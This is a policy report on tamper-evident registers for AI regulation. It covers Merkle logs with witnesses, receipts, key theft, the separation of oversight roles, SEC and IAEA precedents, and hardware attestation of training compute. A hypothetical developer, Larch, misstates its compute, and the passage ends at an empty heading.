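Exchanging signed roots can expose a log that maintains two histories, but a root does not contain the missing certificate, so the monitor cannot tell whether the certificate was false or which authority to blame. A dishonest log could hide a genuine certificate to cast suspicion on an honest authority.

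Anyone who relies on an entry in an AI register should keep the whole entry and its receipt as well as the signed root. Suppose a customer sees Larch's test results in the log before buying access to its model, and the regulator later shows an inspector a log without them. The signed root could prove that the regulator had shown two histories, and the saved entry would show what had disappeared.

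All these results depend on the monitor being honest. A dishonest monitor can receive a false certificate and do nothing, and nobody can tell whether it ignored the evidence or never received it. Treitz shows that signed receipts from the monitor would fix this, but presents the idea as a demonstration rather than a finished design.

### Write-once storage and blockchains

Write-once storage and blockchains are alternatives to Merkle logs for keeping records unchanged. Write-once storage includes discs that nobody can rewrite and cloud services that prevent anyone from overwriting or deleting a file before a set date. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and extend by agreement. Anyone can join a public blockchain, while a private one has a fixed list of members.

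| | Write-once storage | Merkle log with witnesses | Blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be honest | Whoever manages the storage and shows it to readers | Enough witnesses to prevent a split view | Private: more than two-thirds of members, in the classical design; public: those who control most of the computing power or money that secures it |
| Confidentiality | Only the storage manager needs access | Witnesses see roots and proofs, not entries | Everyone with a copy can read what is on it, so sensitive records need hashes or encryption |
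| Deletion | Impossible before the set date, short of destroying the storage | The regulator can delete the text and keep its hash | Very difficult for anything on the ledger; files stored elsewhere can go |
| Cost | Low, but the regulator cannot reuse the space | Low for the log; several bodies must run witnesses | Private: every member stores and checks the ledger; public: fees can be unpredictable |

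Write-once storage protects well against accidents and tampering by junior staff, but whoever runs the store can still copy everything to a new disc with one entry changed, or show different readers different discs.

A private blockchain run by several regulators would resemble a log with witnesses, except that every member would hold all the data. The extra copies would protect against loss but give thieves more places to steal from. A public blockchain makes more sense as an outside timestamp. The regulator could post one root a day, which would reveal nothing about individual entries and keep the fees small.

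A Merkle log with witnesses and write-once backups seems the best choice for most regulators. They would not have to design every part of it, because IETF's *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* already describes a general service that records signed statements in a permanent sequence and issues a receipt for each one, although its examples come from the software industry.

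### Receipts and delay

A log cannot protect a record before the developer files it, and a record can also be lost shortly after filing. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, points out that if a system confirms a record before saving it to permanent storage, a crash can erase the record after the sender has been told it is safe. Beshane built a prototype that logs decisions about AI requests and signs a receipt for each, stating whether the record had reached permanent storage. In the main test, waiting for permanent storage raised the median time from 0.14 milliseconds to 16 milliseconds and cut the number of records per second from about 27,000 to about 240.

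That delay is a serious problem for a busy AI service but not for a regulator with a few thousand filings a year. The regulator could wait much longer and give Larch a receipt containing the inclusion proof and a root that enough witnesses had countersigned, instead of a promise to add the entry within a day. Larch could then check its receipt without contacting the regulator again.

If the regulator never sends a receipt, Larch cannot prove that it filed anything. Larch might also falsely claim to have filed. Sending each filing to a second, independent log would settle most such disputes, as long as a filing counts under the rules only once the developer has a receipt.

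### Stolen keys and lost logs

Someone who steals the regulator's signing key can sign a false history, which might fool anyone who had not kept an earlier root. Requiring witnesses to countersign each root guards against this, because honest witnesses will refuse any root that is inconsistent with the last one they saw. The thief might still add new entries, but could not forge a developer's signature on them.

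In 2020, attackers gained access to the signing key of DigiCert's CT2 certificate log through a flaw in server-management software, and DigiCert closed the log to new entries. For a planned closure, Laurie and colleagues recommend that the operator stop accepting submissions, wait until every promised entry is in the tree, publish a final signed root and keep the log available to readers. Once the final root is public, the operator can destroy the key.

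Another defence is to change the key over time, so that someone who steals the current one cannot alter older entries undetected. Xing and colleagues trace this approach to early research on secure logs. Signatures also have to remain convincing for as long as the records matter. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* recommends ML-DSA-44, a signature method designed to withstand quantum computers.

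If Larch's own key is stolen, Larch could use the theft as an excuse to disown an embarrassing declaration. Countersigned roots limit this excuse. If witnesses countersigned a root containing the declaration in March, and Larch says its key was stolen in June, the thief could not have filed the declaration. Rules should require developers to report a stolen key promptly, so that they cannot choose a convenient theft date years later.

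Witnesses cannot restore a lost log, because they hold only roots and nobody can reconstruct an entry from its hash. If a fire destroys the regulator's servers, Larch can resubmit its declaration with its receipt. Anyone can use the inclusion proof in the receipt to check the declaration against the root that witnesses countersigned when Larch first filed it. But Larch has little reason to resubmit a declaration it regrets, so the regulator needs complete copies of the log in several places, with at least one outside its control.

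## Who holds the log, who may read it and who checks the holder

One body should not do all of the work of accepting filings, signing the log, auditing entries and settling disputes, because a dishonest official there could falsify a record and block any complaint about it. For most countries, the best arrangement is probably a regulator that keeps the log, outside witnesses who countersign it, and auditors whom the developers neither choose nor pay.

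### Five jobs to keep apart

An intake office receives each filing, checks the developer's signature and issues a receipt. It should accept every correctly signed filing, even if the figure seems implausible, because an office that can refuse filings can keep awkward ones out of the log.

A separate office should hold the key that signs the roots. If the intake staff also held the key, one of them could discard a declaration before it reached the tree and sign a root that left it out. The key holders should compare the receipts with the new entries before they sign. The key should work only when, say, two of three named officials approve.

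Auditors compare the entries with outside evidence, such as billing records and transcripts. Suppose an auditor approves Larch's figure of 8 × 10^25 and later realises that the true figure was 3 × 10^26. If the auditor also ran the log, they could replace the original audit report with a more cautious one.

Auditors also need independence from developers. An auditor hired under the Illinois law, for example, depends on the developer for next year's contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor. Under its proposal, someone other than the audited company must pay for the stricter audits. A regulator could arrange this by charging every developer a levy and assigning the auditors itself.

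The witnesses should have different funders and, ideally, answer to different governments. No ministry, company or donor should control more than one, because a few colluding witnesses could hide a split view or stall the log. Witnesses never read the entries, so a university, a foreign regulator or a campaign group could do the job without security clearance. Even Larch's competitors would be useful, because they would object if the regulator rewrote an entry in Larch's favour. Auditors are a poor choice, since they might countersign a second history that hid their own mistakes.

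A court or ombudsman settles disputes, such as whether Larch filed on time or may withhold a transcript. If the regulator settled them itself, it could insist that its log was right even when Larch's receipt proved otherwise. Some disputes need an answer within days, so *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for rapid independent mediation of access disputes. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it.

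Outside approval matters most when a change to the log has immediate consequences. McKernon and colleagues want businesses to use only registered models, so an official could take Larch's model off the market by deleting its registration. Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that verification can centralise information and power. They suggest that several parties approve any enforcement action when a tool for checking compliance can also punish a breach.

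### Where to keep the log

| Arrangement | Who could rewrite the log unnoticed | What happens if the keeper fails | Who can read confidential entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator | Its own staff | Recovery depends on its backups | The regulator |
| One regulator with independent witnesses | Its staff, with help from enough witnesses | Recovery depends on its backups, because witnesses hold only roots | The regulator |
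| Private custodian under public supervision | The custodian's staff, unless witnesses countersign | Bankruptcy or a sale could interrupt access | The custodian and its supervisor |
| Several national authorities with copies | The authorities acting together | Another authority can restore the log | Every authority, unless the copies are encrypted |

A single regulator is the cheapest option, but developers and the public have to trust its officials. Adding witnesses costs little and removes much of the need for that trust.

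A private custodian might recruit good engineers more easily than a government could. But if developers pay the custodian and can switch to a rival, the custodian has a reason to please them. The public supervisor would need its own copy of the log and the right to appoint a new custodian.

Several national authorities could hold copies of one another's records to protect them from fire, war or a government that wanted to destroy them. But Larch may not want its secrets in five countries. The home regulator can encrypt the copies it sends abroad and keep the key, so that foreign hosts can return the data but not read it. It must store the key in more than one place, because a fire that destroyed the log could also destroy the only key and make every copy useless.

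### Who can read what

Access could have three levels:

- **The public** sees every signed root, the number of entries, the filing dates and a list of overdue developers.
- **The regulator** also reads declarations, test plans, scores and audit reports in confidence.
- **The developer** keeps model weights and raw transcripts, while the regulator holds commitments to them. Auditors can inspect the originals on the developer's premises or in a secure test environment.

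Even the date of a filing can reveal something to competitors. If Larch files a final compute declaration on May 3, they will know that it has finished training a model. The regulator could wait three months before publishing the dates of individual filings, as long as witnesses countersign every root on time.

Larch should commit to each field of a record separately, with a fresh random number for each. The regulator could then publish the success rate and its random number, and anyone could check the rate against its commitment without seeing the test questions. With one commitment for the whole record, a reader would need every field to check any of them.

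Test transcripts may contain dangerous material, such as working instructions for attacking a power grid or growing a pathogen. Only a few cleared specialists should read this material, on computers with no network connection. Other officials should get a redacted version with its own hash in the log. Transcripts may also name testers or users. Developers can replace these names with code numbers before filing and store the list matching names to numbers separately.

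The rules could require Larch to deposit encrypted copies of the transcripts from its most important evaluations with the regulator, in case Larch loses or withholds the originals. Software can split the decryption key into three shares, one each for Larch, the regulator and a court, so that any two shares recover it. The regulator would need a second share, from Larch or the court, to read the transcripts, so Larch could not block an inspection that the court had approved. The regulator should arrange to open a few deposits at random, because an encrypted file looks much the same whether it contains transcripts or nonsense.

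These deposits would make the regulator a target for thieves. A Merkle tree reveals when someone has altered an entry, but not when someone has copied one. The best protection is to hold less, since nobody can steal weights from the regulator if Larch never hands them over. Encrypting each developer's entries with a different key also limits the damage from a stolen key. The regulator should record each time an official opens an entry and have witnesses countersign those records too, because an official who sold secrets would want to delete them.

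Declarations take up so little space that the regulator can keep them permanently. Even 5,000 filings a year at 100 kilobytes each would need half a gigabyte a year. Transcripts are larger and more sensitive, so developers could delete them after a fixed period, provided no dispute is open and nobody still uses the model or any models derived from it.

### How Wall Street keeps unalterable records

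The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has had rules against tampering with brokers' electronic records since 1997. Its Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep some records for six years and many others for three, according to eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*. A broker that closes must still keep its records for the rest of the period. The SEC can demand copies at any time, but the broker or its contractor holds the originals.

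Until 2023, brokers had to store electronic records in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. They also had to give access to an outside party, which promised to download the records for regulators if the broker failed to.

In 2016, FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million for failing to keep records in the required format. At some firms, the failures affected hundreds of millions of records, according to Hunton's *FINRA Issues $14.4 Million Fines*.

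Even where firms complied, SEC examiners rarely used the unalterable copy because it was awkward to search. They typically read records from brokers' ordinary systems and requested the unalterable copy only if they suspected tampering, as the SEC (2022) acknowledged when it revised the rule. An alteration that aroused no suspicion could therefore go unnoticed. An AI regulator can avoid this by having its software hash every document an inspector opens and compare the result with the log.

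The revised rule lets brokers use their everyday systems if those systems keep a dated trail of every change and can recreate the original record. A broker can also appoint one of its own executives instead of the outsider. Critics of the old requirement had complained that outside access exposed firms to leaks and cyberattacks. NCC Group, a security company, replied that brokers had more reason to cooperate when regulators had another way to get the records. Both points are fair, but the new option gives firms more control over records that could be used as evidence against them.

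The most expensive failures involved messages that firms never archived. The Trusted Professional's *Wall Street Firms Settle with SEC over Electronic Record-Keeping Failures* reported that 16 firms agreed in 2022 to pay more than $1.1 billion for failing to preserve electronic communications. In another round, 26 firms paid about $390 million. CFO Dive reported that supervisors and senior managers had also used unapproved channels, and that the missing messages hampered investigations. According to Cook and Ruppert's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Settlements*, the SEC settled further cases in January 2025 on much lighter terms.

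Brokers are easier to check than AI developers, because the other party to a trade has its own record of it. A developer that trains a model in its own data centre has no such counterparty. The SEC also applies the trail of changes only to final records, such as a daily list of trades, not to drafts. An evaluation log has to begin earlier, with the plan for the test.

### How nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras

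The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, collects much more evidence of its own. Governments declare their material and report changes, while plant operators keep detailed accounts. Inspectors compare the two and take measurements. For each area, they calculate:

unaccounted material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

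Suppose a store starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 30 kg. It should contain 110 kg. If inspectors measure 108 kg, they have to decide whether measurement error explains the missing 2 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb.

Inspectors seal containers they have measured, so on the next visit they can check the seal instead of measuring the contents again. Cameras record what happens between visits. A hash reveals tampering, as a seal does, but inspectors know what was in the container when they sealed it. A regulator that hashes Larch's declaration on arrival has not checked whether the declaration is accurate.

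Independent measurements have exposed false declarations. In 1992, samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. In Iraq, however, inspectors spent the 1980s checking declared material while the government ran a secret weapons programme.

The IAEA has also lost evidence by leaving it with the country under inspection. In February 2021, Iran stopped giving inspectors the footage from some of their cameras. It kept the cameras running and stored the recordings, promising to release them if sanctions ended. Inspectors still did not have the footage when Iran removed 27 cameras in June 2022. The IAEA could no longer account for Iran's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. A regulator that leaves every transcript with the developer takes a similar risk, which is a good reason to require encrypted deposits.

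Nuclear accounting can reveal theft because stolen plutonium is missing from the store, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original untouched. Computing time is closer to plutonium, since an auditor can add up the hours that chips ran, but no stock remains to measure afterwards. The IAEA cannot fine a government and has to refer serious breaches to its member states and the UN Security Council, whereas a national regulator can penalise a company directly.

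### The dispute over secret results

In August 2026, Axios reported that the White House would not publish its updated framework for voluntary tests of advanced AI models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not know which companies the framework covered, who the evaluators were, what criteria they used or what they found. People could suspect favouritism if the government approved a model, or a political grudge if it blocked one. The institute accepts secrecy for details that would help attackers, but not for basic definitions and criteria.

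The case for confidential filing is that disclosure would expose trade secrets and give attackers a list of weaknesses. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that many of the details take expertise to interpret. Larch might also stop looking for bad results if every one made the news. That would be hard to prevent by law, because requiring Larch to file every test it runs doesn't make it devise harder ones.

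Publishing signed roots addresses very little of the Cato Institute's complaint. A root does not reveal Larch's score, who the testers were or whether 35% was a sensible threshold. After an accident, an inquiry could use the root to check that the test report officials produce is the one they had when they approved the model. This makes a cover-up harder, but the public might wait years for the result.

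To satisfy the critics, the regulator would have to publish its criteria, the evaluators' names and a conclusion for each model. It could still withhold test questions, hacking methods and trade secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar division, with redacted or summarised reports for the public and full ones for company boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. The law could also require the regulator to publish each confidential entry after ten years unless a court extended the period. Anyone could then check the entry against the root from the day Larch filed it.

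A secret test that stops a dangerous release protects people even if they never hear about it, so the Cato Institute goes too far in arguing that a framework which raises more questions than it answers is worse than none. But outsiders cannot tell such a test from one that missed the danger, which leaves them no basis for trusting the next approval.

### Capture, staffing and levels of assurance

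A regulator can keep the log intact and never act on what it shows. Its staff may hope for jobs at the companies they supervise, or depend on those companies to explain the technology. Witnesses would keep countersigning the roots, because the log had not been altered. The regulator should therefore publish how many entries it checked each year, how many it found to be false and what it did about the false ones.

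Those checks require staff, and regulators can lose staff quickly. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year End Update* (2026) reports that the SEC's headcount fell by about 15% between October 2024 and May 2025, to about 4,200. An AI regulator would probably be far smaller. If it had ten inspectors and each took two weeks to check an entry, they could check about 230 entries a year, or 8% of a log with 3,000 new entries. They should choose many of these at random so that developers cannot predict which entries will be checked.

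Private auditors could add capacity, but readers need to know how thorough each audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Its cost figures are rough estimates, and its dates for reaching the top two levels assume heavy investment.

| Level | What auditors do | What could still escape them | Cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
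| AAL-1 | Test one system for weeks or a few months, with limited inside information | Deliberate concealment and undisclosed training runs | $300,000–$600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2 | Spend months examining systems, internal documents and samples of logs, and repeat some tests | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Monitor the company for years, with full access to models and detailed compute accounts | Collusion, compromised monitoring or compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
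| AAL-4 | Verify continuously, with hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Unknown evasion methods or cryptographic flaws | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. An AAL-1 audit would probably miss Larch's false compute figure, because auditors at that level take a company's statements largely at face value. AAL-2 auditors would see records of how Larch allocated its chips. They might find the month that an engineer forgot, but a consistent set of forged records could fool them. Each audit report in the log should state its level, so that readers don't mistake a few weeks of testing for a search for fraud.

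Some contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and could benefit if auditing grew. Even so, the paper describes AAL-3 as very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible.

An accurate audit can still mislead. A developer usually has many versions of a model, and an audit of its main product may not cover a riskier version that only its staff use. A report can also go out of date within days if the developer changes a filter or gives the model a new tool. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that conclusions lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. The log could support this by marking an audit as out of date whenever the developer files a material change.

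Somebody must also check the auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the accounting firms that audit US public companies. The body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. At AAL-3, an oversight body would also receive unredacted reports and could inspect the audit. Its staff would therefore need the same restrictions on access to developers' secrets as the regulator's staff.

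## Why records from developer-controlled hardware can be false

An auditor who doubts Larch's compute figure could ask for measurements from the chips. Those measurements pass through firmware, servers and management software before reaching the regulator, and a developer that owns its data centre controls most of that path. Chips can sign statements about the software they are running, which makes a false figure harder to produce. But the regulator still has to trust the chip's designer, the company that approves its firmware and anyone with physical access to the machine.

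### From the chip to the log

Larch's second model ran on 20,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip performed about 3.1 × 10^21 operations. The total of 6.2 × 10^25 would reach the log in these steps:

| Step | What happens | Who controls it | What depends on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | Circuits on the chip count operations | The chip's designer, and on today's chips also the user | The count matches the work |
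| Firmware | The chip's built-in software reads the counter | Whoever signs the firmware, usually the chip company | The reading matches the count |
| Host computer | The server collects readings from its chips | The developer or its cloud provider | No reading changes or disappears |
| Cluster software | A program adds up thousands of chips and assigns the work to a model | The developer or its cloud provider | The total covers every chip that took part |
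| Developer's report | Staff apply the counting rule and sign a declaration | The developer | The declared figure follows from the measurements |
| Regulator's log | The log stores the declaration | The regulator, with witnesses | The declaration stays as the developer filed it |

Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions and data transfers, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Engineers use these counters to find out why a program is slow, so the user can reset them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes secure meters that users could not reset. A meter would also have to keep its value when the power goes off. Saving the count after every operation would wear out the memory, so the chip might save it once an hour and carry a small reserve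 of power to store the latest value if the supply fails.

Even a perfect meter would count everything the chip did, including recomputation and work on other models. The cluster software has to determine which of that work counts toward a model's training total. If it leaves out 5,000 of Larch's 20,000 chips, the total falls to 4.7 × 10^25, even though every counter is correct.

The missing chips would be hard to notice from inside the cluster, because a server or network switch mostly detects only the components connected directly to it. Nvidia's cluster-management software can map the whole cluster, but the developer or its cloud provider runs that software. O'Gara and colleagues think it is unclear whether a regulator could require such software without leaving easy ways to tamper with it.

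O'Gara and colleagues point out that even a secure signing module will sign a false number if it receives one. The regulator would therefore want the chip itself to sign the count before sending it to the host computer.

### How a chip attests to its software

Attestation is meant to show the regulator which software produced a reading. It works like this:

1. The chip gets its own private key during manufacture, and the chip company vouches for the matching public key.
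2. When the chip starts, it checks the signature on its firmware and refuses to load anything that the approved signer has not signed. This is called secure boot.
3. The chip hashes the firmware and other important software as they load. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
4. The regulator sends the chip a fresh random number, so that nobody can reply with a statement from last month.
5. The chip signs a statement that contains the measurements, the random number and, if the firmware supports it, the reading from the meter.
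6. The regulator checks the signature against the public key, looks for its own random number, and compares the measurements with a list of approved software.

Suppose Larch tries to install firmware that halves the count. Secure boot should refuse to load it. If secure boot failed, the firmware's measurement would not match any version on the regulator's list.

When everything matches, the regulator knows that someone holding the chip's private key signed a statement naming approved software. It infers that the count is right because it knows what the approved software does and assumes that nobody has interfered with the chip.

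### Whom attestation asks the regulator to trust

The records can be trusted only if the chip company built the chip according to its design, with no hidden way around the meter, and kept no copy of the private key. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that the chip generate its own key so that nobody has a copy.

The firmware signer must approve only versions that count correctly. If it approves a faulty one, every chip running that version becomes unreliable. Old versions without a meter may also carry valid signatures, so the chip must refuse to revert to them. The signer is usually the chip company, but Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to transfer the signing power to the body that checks compliance. A regulator that accepted this power would need engineers who can review firmware, and their mistakes could stop data centres across the country.

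One company can also hold all of these roles. Google designs its own AI chips, and O'Gara and colleagues list Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI among the companies with chip projects. If the same company designs the chip, signs its firmware, owns the data centre and trains the model, attestation adds little evidence beyond the company's own claims.

Physical access to the hardware can also make its records unreliable. Cloud companies sell the use of trusted execution environments as "confidential computing". In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines forged attestations, including for Nvidia's confidential computing, in a result known as TEE.fail. Intel considers such attacks out of scope for its technology.

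That position is defensible for a cloud company whose guards keep strangers away from its servers, but it doesn't help a regulator when the developer it suspects owns the building and employs the guards. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that today's trusted execution environments were not designed to be physically secure against an operator whom nobody trusts or inspects. The sealed model tests that Schnabl and colleagues proposed have the same weakness if the developer hosts the machine.

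Training also involves many chips at once, which confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support in 2025. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, noted that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would, so newer chips may have partly solved this problem. Even so, a regulator that received 20,000 honest statements would need a way to confirm that none were missing.

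### Recording training from inside the chip

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips themselves record traces of training, instead of leaving this to the developer's software. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights into shards, one per chip. Training keeps changing the weights, so the shard on a chip at a given moment is a kind of fingerprint of the training up to then.

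The chip would record its shard as follows:

1. At a random moment, the firmware briefly freezes the chip.
2. It copies the shard to the host computer, which saves the copy in the developer's own storage.
3. It hashes the shard, and the chip signs the hash with its private key.
4. The chip sends the signed hash to a central server that the regulator trusts.
5. The chip waits for the server to acknowledge receipt, and only then goes back to work.

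The moments have to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could swap in other weights just before each one. Because of the acknowledgement, disconnecting the chip from the network stops the training instead of leaving a gap in the record. For data centres with no outside connection, Shavit suggests storing the hashes in a part of the chip that only the firmware can write to, where an inspector can read them later.

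The server never receives the weights. If an inspector later asks for the shard behind a hash, the developer has to produce the saved copy. As with commitments, failing to do so would have to count as a breach. The developer then has to connect the shard to a declared run using a training transcript, a detailed record of how that run proceeded.

In Shavit's worked examples, each chip records its shard once every ten days on average. At that rate, Larch's 20,000 chips would send 2,000 hashes a day, or 180,000 over the run. The regulator could easily store these, since at 32 bytes each they would take up less than six megabytes.

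Larch would have a harder time. Its model has 5 × 10^11 parameters, which take up a terabyte at two bytes each. If Larch spread each copy of the model over 64 chips, every shard would be about 16 gigabytes, and the 180,000 saved shards would fill 2.8 petabytes. Pausing chips to save shards could also slow training, because chips that train together may all have to wait for the one that has stopped. With a hash due somewhere in the cluster every 43 seconds, a one-second pause each time would lengthen the run by about 2%. Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1% far more readily than one of 20%.

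The regulator's server should therefore acknowledge a hash as soon as it is in permanent storage, without making the chip wait for witnesses to countersign a new root. The server would also need a backup, because an outage would soon halt every large training run in the country.

### Whether current chips could do this

Shavit's design needs a chip that can do the following:

- load only signed firmware, and refuse to return to older versions
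- attest to the firmware it is running
- sign, encrypt and authenticate messages
- let the firmware interrupt other work, read the chip's memory and use its processor to compute hashes

Some current chips have important parts of this. Ansari reports that the H100 has secure boot, remote attestation and keys fused into it at the factory. Nvidia has also used signed firmware to limit customers' cryptocurrency mining on some graphics cards. But no chip company is known to ship firmware that records weights in this way, and Ansari judges that the whole approach still needs research and development.

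Many of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips sold by 2023 lacked the necessary security features, which may be impossible to add. Shavit suggests permanently pairing a chip that can't attest to its firmware with a host processor that can. The regulator would then also have to trust the host processor and its link to the chip.

The firmware would also have to find the weights, which different programs store in different parts of memory. It could record the program and where the developer says the weights are, so that somebody can check the claim later. Alternatively, a trusted server could approve each program before the chip runs it, much as Apple approves iPhone apps. But that would let the regulator's server decide which programs the chip can run, which is a lot of power to grant just to measure compute.

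AI chips can also run climate models and other scientific work, which firmware cannot easily distinguish from training. Shavit concludes that some chips will need exemptions until somebody solves this problem. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the developer lets the regulator monitor.

### Weaknesses in the security of AI chips

Baker and colleagues think the security features of current AI chips, and of the next generation, are unlikely to be robust. They list six weaknesses:

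- Similar features have a mixed record. According to Intel, 55 vulnerabilities came to light in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies.
- Chip companies neglect some good practices. They rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and Nvidia's AI chips have no region that handles security and nothing else.
- Better security can slow a chip down or delay its release, so companies have a commercial reason to settle for less.
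- The regulator may not trust everyone who designed and manufactured the chip.
- The chip may run in a building, and on a network, that the developer controls.
- Nobody can usually repair a flaw in the hardware after manufacture. Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data centre chips in 2023, and replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Baker and colleagues set a demanding standard because they want a system that would work between hostile governments. Larch has fewer resources than a spy agency, and its engineers might report it. Some products have also become much more secure. In the early 2010s, hobbyists regularly broke the secure boot on iPhones, but the publicly known methods now work only on phones that haven't been updated for years.

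O'Gara and colleagues note that data centres replace AI chips about every three years, so a generation of flawed chips will eventually go out of use. But a log keeps its entries much longer. If researchers find in 2029 that anyone could have forged statements from a certain chip, the regulator will have years of signed entries that it can no longer fully rely on.

### Other sources of evidence

A regulator can avoid relying on the developer's chips alone, but every alternative asks it to trust somebody else.

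| Evidence | Whom the regulator must trust | What it could miss | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's records | The provider | Work in the developer's own data centre or with another provider | Available now |
| Tamper-evident enclosures | Their makers and the inspectors | Tampering that has ended in a false record before the next inspection | Inspections are possible now; enclosures need testing on AI chips |
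| Separate guarantee processor | Its designers and makers, and whoever signs its updates | Work on chips that don't have one | Needs research and development |
| Regulator's own test machines | Its own staff and the chip company | Anything that the developer doesn't bring to be tested | Possible on a small scale for model tests; harder for training |

### Cloud providers

A cloud provider's billing records are the easiest second source to obtain. Suppose Larch trained its first model, the one with the false declaration, on 100,000 rented chips for 87 days. At their full speed of 10^15 operations per second, those chips could have performed 7.5 × 10^26 operations. The true total of 3 × 10^26 is 40% of that maximum. The declared 8 × 10^25 would be 11%, well below the usual range of 20% to 60%.

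The records don't prove that Larch lied, since it might have left the chips idle or used them for something else. But Larch would have to explain to an inspector why it paid for so much hardware that it didn't use. A smaller lie would have been safer for Larch, because declaring 2.2 × 10^26 would have implied a plausible utilisation of 29%.

Heim and colleagues explain that providers can often make a more precise estimate than this upper limit. Many already monitor power and network traffic to keep their clusters healthy, and some record how busy each chip is. With that information, a provider could estimate how many operations Larch's chips performed, as well as how many they could have performed, without reading Larch's code or data.

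The provider should file these records directly with the regulator each month, because records that come through Larch are no more reliable than any other document Larch supplies. Heim and colleagues also want providers to record how fast a customer uses compute, not just the total, because a customer that uses several providers may not reach a reporting threshold at any one of them.

Providers' lack of independence is a bigger problem, because many leading developers own data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do. A partner has a reason to protect its best customer, although it would risk penalties itself. If Larch owns the data centre, the provider is another department of Larch. Heim and colleagues argue that the same duties should apply to internal use, so that a company cannot escape them by failing to list itself as a customer.

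Internal records are still useful because they come from different staff and software than the declaration does, and a false declaration would have to agree with them. But they are not independent evidence, because one executive can give orders to both the staff who keep the records and the staff who prepare the declaration. For independent evidence, the regulator would have to go to the company that sold the chips or the utility that supplied the power.

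### Tamper-evident enclosures

A sealed case around a server lets an inspector see whether anyone has opened it. Ansari argues that hardware used for governance should be tamper-evident, like a nuclear inspector's seals, but need not be tamper-proof. Larch would know that even if it got away with a forgery at first, it might later have to explain a broken seal.

Shavit expects inspections to reveal tampering because most physical attacks damage a chip in ways that are very hard to hide. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the connections between a chip and the components around it also need protection. It would therefore be sensible to seal the whole server and to inspect a random sample without telling the developer which ones.

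Seals on servers are hard to maintain in practice because servers break. Erben and colleagues give a figure of one hardware failure every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips, which would mean about ten a day for Larch's 20,000. An inspector can't attend hundreds of repairs during a single training run, so approved technicians would have to open and reseal the cases, and the regulator would have to trust them. Each repair should go in the log with the old and new seal numbers.

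AI chips also draw hundreds of watts, so an enclosure has to let heat out without giving anyone a way in. Some designs would erase the chip's private key when they detect an intrusion. This protects the key, but a false alarm would erase it too. If each chip in Larch had its own enclosure, and each enclosure gave a false alarm once in ten years, the cluster would have five or six false alarms a day. Many anti-tamper techniques already exist, but O'Gara and colleagues note that nobody has tested them extensively on chips this fast and hot.

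### A separate guarantee processor

Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious device called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, much simpler processor. This guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything else, so it can monitor all data and instructions going in or out. It counts the chip's work and signs the result.

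Guarantee processors could also authenticate one another, combine their counts, and certify that the whole cluster used less than 10^26 operations, without revealing the exact figure or relying on the developer's cluster software to do the addition. This would remove several steps that Larch controls between the counter and the log.

The guarantee processor does only one job, so engineers can design it for security instead of speed. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source, so that a regulator, a developer and a foreign government can each check it for hidden functions. They would also have to trust the supply chain, because a published design doesn't show that the factory followed it. If someone tampered with the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the signing key and could permanently disable the AI chip. That circuit would have no connection to the guarantee processor,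 so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

The rules for firmware updates may be more contentious than the electronics. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors could block their chips unless they receive new firmware regularly, perhaps every three months. This would spread security fixes quickly, but whoever signs the updates could then shut down a company's data centres by withholding one. Petrie and colleagues would let different groups hold this power, from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of governments. A regulator that only wants honest compute figures doesn't need the power to shut down chips, and would probably meet less resistance without it.

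Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to check only simpler rules. Ansari adds that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that published research has not yet established how much it would slow the AI chip.

### Machines run by the regulator

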